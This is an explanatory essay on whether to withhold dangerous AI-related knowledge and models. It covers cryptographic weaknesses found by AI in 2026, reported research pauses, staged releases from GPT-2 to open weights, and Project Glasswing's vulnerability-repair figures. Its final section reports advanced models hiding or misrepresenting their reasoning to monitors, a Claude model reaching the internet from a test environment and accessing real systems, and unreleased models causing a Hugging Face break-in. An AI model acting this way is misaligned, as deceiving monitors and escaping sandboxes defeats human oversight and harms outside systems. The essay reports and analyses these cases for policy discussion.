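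The US government removed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, partly because the software was already abroad. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP had spread over the internet in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges, and MIT Press published the program's code as a printed book, which people could legally export. US companies also complained of losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shopping needed strong encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded federal judges that source code was protected speech. Some of the weak settings made for export stayed in common software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

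This history is good evidence that a country cannot confine a method that foreigners already have, though it is often used to argue more broadly that nobody can control mathematics. But the controls also did harm by keeping a protective tool from people who needed it, an objection that does not apply in the same way to keeping an attack secret.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for the digital signatures that let a computer check who sent a message. It cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Claude found this attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The other was on a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, weakened by using only 7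 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on that version.

Neither attack threatened a system in use. Anthropic showed the first attack to HAWK's designers in June, consulted the US government and then published full papers, with demonstration code for the HAWK attack. It also published some of the researcher's prompts, which in Bostrom's terms gave others a template as well as data. In its post, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects.

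In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

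The flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting a line of code cannot fix them. Users have to move to other algorithms, which takes years. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new standards do not share the weaknesses. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the federal deadline for the move is 2030, brought forward from 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

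Because replacements exist, defenders can start work without knowing how the attacks operate. This makes withholding the methods much easier to justify than it was for bird flu. But the official statements also left out which algorithms are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes outsiders trying to work out which ones are. One cryptographer drew inferences from the algorithms the NSA flagged in its guidance, and another passed on a tip from a source. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to hurried upgrades that take down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

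People were confused about the NSA's warning. Otto's report connected it to papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI later said the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official reassuring people that "Bank accounts are not being drained."

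Naming the weak algorithms while withholding the attacks would help organisations decide what to replace first. It would also narrow an attacker's search, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. However, attackers can read the same public hints as everyone else, so official secrecy becomes less useful with each good public guess.

### Was the research paused?

The joint statement announces no pause. It calls testing models for cryptographic ability "best practice" and cites an argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The reports of a pause come from journalists, and they differ in how far they go:

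- The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography.
- VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote for Axios that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was "unclear if all did".
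- A Reuters report of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), went furthest. Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. Soghoian and other commentators treat the pause as established, but they rely on the same Reuters report. The three companies probably stopped at least some of this work, though none has publicly said which experiments the pause covered. The joint statement doesn't contradict this, since a company can defend a kind of research while pausing it at the government's request.

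### For and against stopping the work

A pause and secrecy both aim to keep attacks away from people who would use them, and a pause does so by preventing research that could otherwise be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Bostrom argues more generally that a country far ahead of its rivals may lose by racing further ahead, because its discoveries eventually leak and its rivals advance with it.

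The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts careful disclosure, including time to assess a discovery and prepare a response, but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and she thinks nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

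Researchers especially need to keep attacking lattice-based standards while organisations are moving to them. Anthropic's lattice papers described a theoretical quantum attack that, according to Goldwasser, would need astronomical resources. Otto reports that the work left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Severe flaws can also surface late, as with SIKE, an earlier candidate for a post-quantum standard that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. A pause that covered such tests would leave people moving to new algorithms without some of the best tools for checking them.

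Exempting only the defensive work would be hard. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who points out that developers must look for attacks to make a new algorithm resistant, and that those attacks can probably be used against older algorithms. Altman thinks the government is right to decide how the work proceeds. Mowshowitz agrees, and estimates that a pause gains between a few months and a year or two, but he expects it to leave defenders knowing less about what will break and when. He also notes that the companies continue to train better models, so anyone who stole one could use it to do the cryptography research.

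The objection that someone else will make the discovery anyway is unusually strong here, because rivals use similar tools. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz thinks they would take closer to 12 months to make the same discoveries. A pause by American companies does not delay an independent discovery and only reduces the chance that a rival gets there sooner by theft. If the delay is 90 days, the discovery could come before Anthropic and OpenAI are sure to have replaced their own cryptography. If it is 12 months, both companies should have finished, but federal agencies working to the 2030 deadline might not have.

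Withholding the methods therefore has better support than halting the research, and it is compatible with Goldwasser's argument. A short halt might still be sensible while the companies improve their security against theft. The longer the halt lasts, the more its benefit depends on rivals not making the same discoveries.

The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, which according to Reuters could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it could have a use for weaknesses that the public needs fixed. In this case it urged people to abandon the vulnerable algorithms, which is some evidence that it put protection first. One of Reuters' sources warned that non-American cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified,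 much as under the "born secret" rule. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

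## AI models withheld or released in stages

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 using models they had not released, so they could withhold the models as well as the findings. A model needs different handling from a finding. Someone who reads about an attack still has to understand it and turn it into working code, but a capable model can do much of this for a person who understands neither the mathematics nor the code.

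A developer also has more control over a model than over a published paper, as long as the model stays on the developer's own computers. Users send it requests and receive answers without holding a copy. The developer can choose its users, limit what the model will do for each of them, watch for misuse and close accounts. This control ends once people can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people can then remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them unmonitored. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot withdraw the first one.

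### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing a result helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against it. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would soon have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. People with middling skills gain most, because experts could have made the discovery themselves and beginners can't use it. Who falls into this middle group depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea mainly helps experts who were close to discovering it, code helps less skilled programmers, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

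Publication helps defenders only if it tells them something new, a remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

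AI that imitates people can be even harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection software would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant share of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publication, so a researcher could accept their conclusion and still decide to publish.

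They also answered the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, urging researchers to ask what the whole field should do instead of weighing the effect of one paper. This is good advice where everyone might adopt the same rule, but it is less useful to a company that expects its rivals to release a similar model whatever it does.

Programmers can patch each software flaw that an AI model finds, but the model can still find others. Withholding such a model is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar one.

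The benefit of giving defenders early access to a model depends on how quickly they repair the flaws it finds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a model that can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It gives the model only to defenders and expects attackers to have an equivalent in five months. If defenders repair 100 flaws a month, 500 will remain when the attackers catch up. If they repair 20 a month, 900 will remain, and even doubling the delay to ten months would leave 800. If they repair none, the delay will only postpone the attacks.

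### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In a staged release like this, the developer publishes a model in steps and watches for misuse between them.

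OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The company gave four outside institutions early access for research and monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation or abuse before. It reported "minimal evidence of misuse" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Some people had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted the discussion, and acknowledged that they could not easily observe the most skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

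Critics thought OpenAI had overreacted. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous. He later argued that their dangers were a reason to publish them, because researchers need the tools to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easily an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

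The more favourable reading is that the delay was useful practice. OpenAI drew up a legal agreement for sharing a model with outside researchers and published a generic version for others to use. Other developers also became more cautious. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

The lack of observed misuse doesn't show which of these readings is right. It could mean that GPT-2 was harmless or that the delay and monitoring worked, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Even if GPT-2 were proven harmless, the staged release could still have been useful as a rehearsal. The better test is whether developers later handled more dangerous models well because of what they had learned in 2019.

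### Open weights

A staged release works only if the weights don't leak between stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta could not get the copies back. That July, Meta itself made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, available to the public.

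In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it wanted officials to be ready to act if the risks grew. It compared what people could do with open-weight models to what they could already do with closed models and other technology, much as Shevlane and Dafoe had asked what attackers would have had anyway.

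Later monitoring suggests that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas in 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to a closed model's from four months earlier. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests are better at measuring the gap between models than at predicting success against a well-guarded company.

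Policy in both countries has mostly favoured open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them, and China's State Council called for support for open-source AI in its AI Plus plan the following month. In the United States, checks before release were still voluntary in autumn 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the government had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models and that in June it had made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already public, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, for a short time. Such an order can work when the company runs the model itself, but it would do little about weights people have already downloaded.

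### The models withheld in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and Anthropic expected that other models would soon be able to as well. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 partners had access at first and that they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June.

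The head start lasted about five months. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Only selected security partners could use it at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

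Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argued that the model's release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that it would also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. This is only mildly reassuring, because the weights had been public for little more than a month and skilled attackers don't usually reveal their tools.

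The head start was worth most if defenders used it to repair software. Anthropic's public figures for 2 November cover the flaws its models found in open-source software:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside experts checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the experts confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
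| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

The security firm VulnCheck compared the last figure with the first, which gives a repair rate of about 0.6%. VulnCheck noted in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total since September but had recorded only 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count of 629 is more complete, because it includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Measured against the flaws that Anthropic had reported, the rate is about 12%, which is a fairer comparison because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

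These figures exclude repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made quietly in their own products, so Glasswing may have achieved much more than the public record shows. But in open-source software, the programme looks like the slow case in the example above. Finding more flaws would not help much, because Anthropic describes human checking as "the rate limiting step" and maintainers spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck.

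The period in which a flaw stays secret is also getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will normally give maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, before it publishes a serious flaw. The stated reason is that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so attackers may already know about an unpatched one. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this reasoning, but maintainers get no extra time or staff to meet the new deadline, and if they miss it, publication will point attackers to a flaw that is still open. Anthropic plans to send patches with its reports where it can, and to agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software.

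Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. On 30 September 2026 it limited the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to prevent misuse by hackers, and gave the US government early access. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on 13 October that the model was available to everyone. Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software, but it may be enough to test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. This was part of Google's plan, since it wanted the testers' feedback before a wider release. A company that withholds a model should therefore say whether it is testing its own safeguards or waiting for others to repair their software, because the second usually takes much longer.

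### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources described a debate over whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Mills does not name the employees, and their accounts are not enough to establish how common these doubts are.

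Reserving a model for internal use keeps it from criminals, but it can still do damage when the company's own staff run it. Anthropic's *Security* news page has a July 2026 entry on three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Mills says unreleased models caused a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Secrecy can make such incidents worse for outsiders, who cannot prepare for a model they do not know exists.

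Internal use also concentrates power. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have already used unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis and to help prove hundreds of other mathematical results. If the companies keep their best models internal, they will have first use of them in every field, including the development of better AI. Z.ai made a similar complaint about cybersecurity. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have access to advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies controlling them through closed models. Z.ai has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Glasswing's record gives it some support, since open-source maintainers do much of the repair work. Anthropic offers to scan important open-source projects for free and share the findings with maintainers, but it keeps control of the model.

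Anthropic conceded much of the objection in its reply to Axios. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would not by themselves make internal use safer, and could keep more powerful models inside the company for longer.

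*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests letting a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, as a partial remedy for the concentration of power. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they reported something unflattering. The board could stop a company from favouring friendly testers, but it would have no role if the company never offered a model to outsiders.
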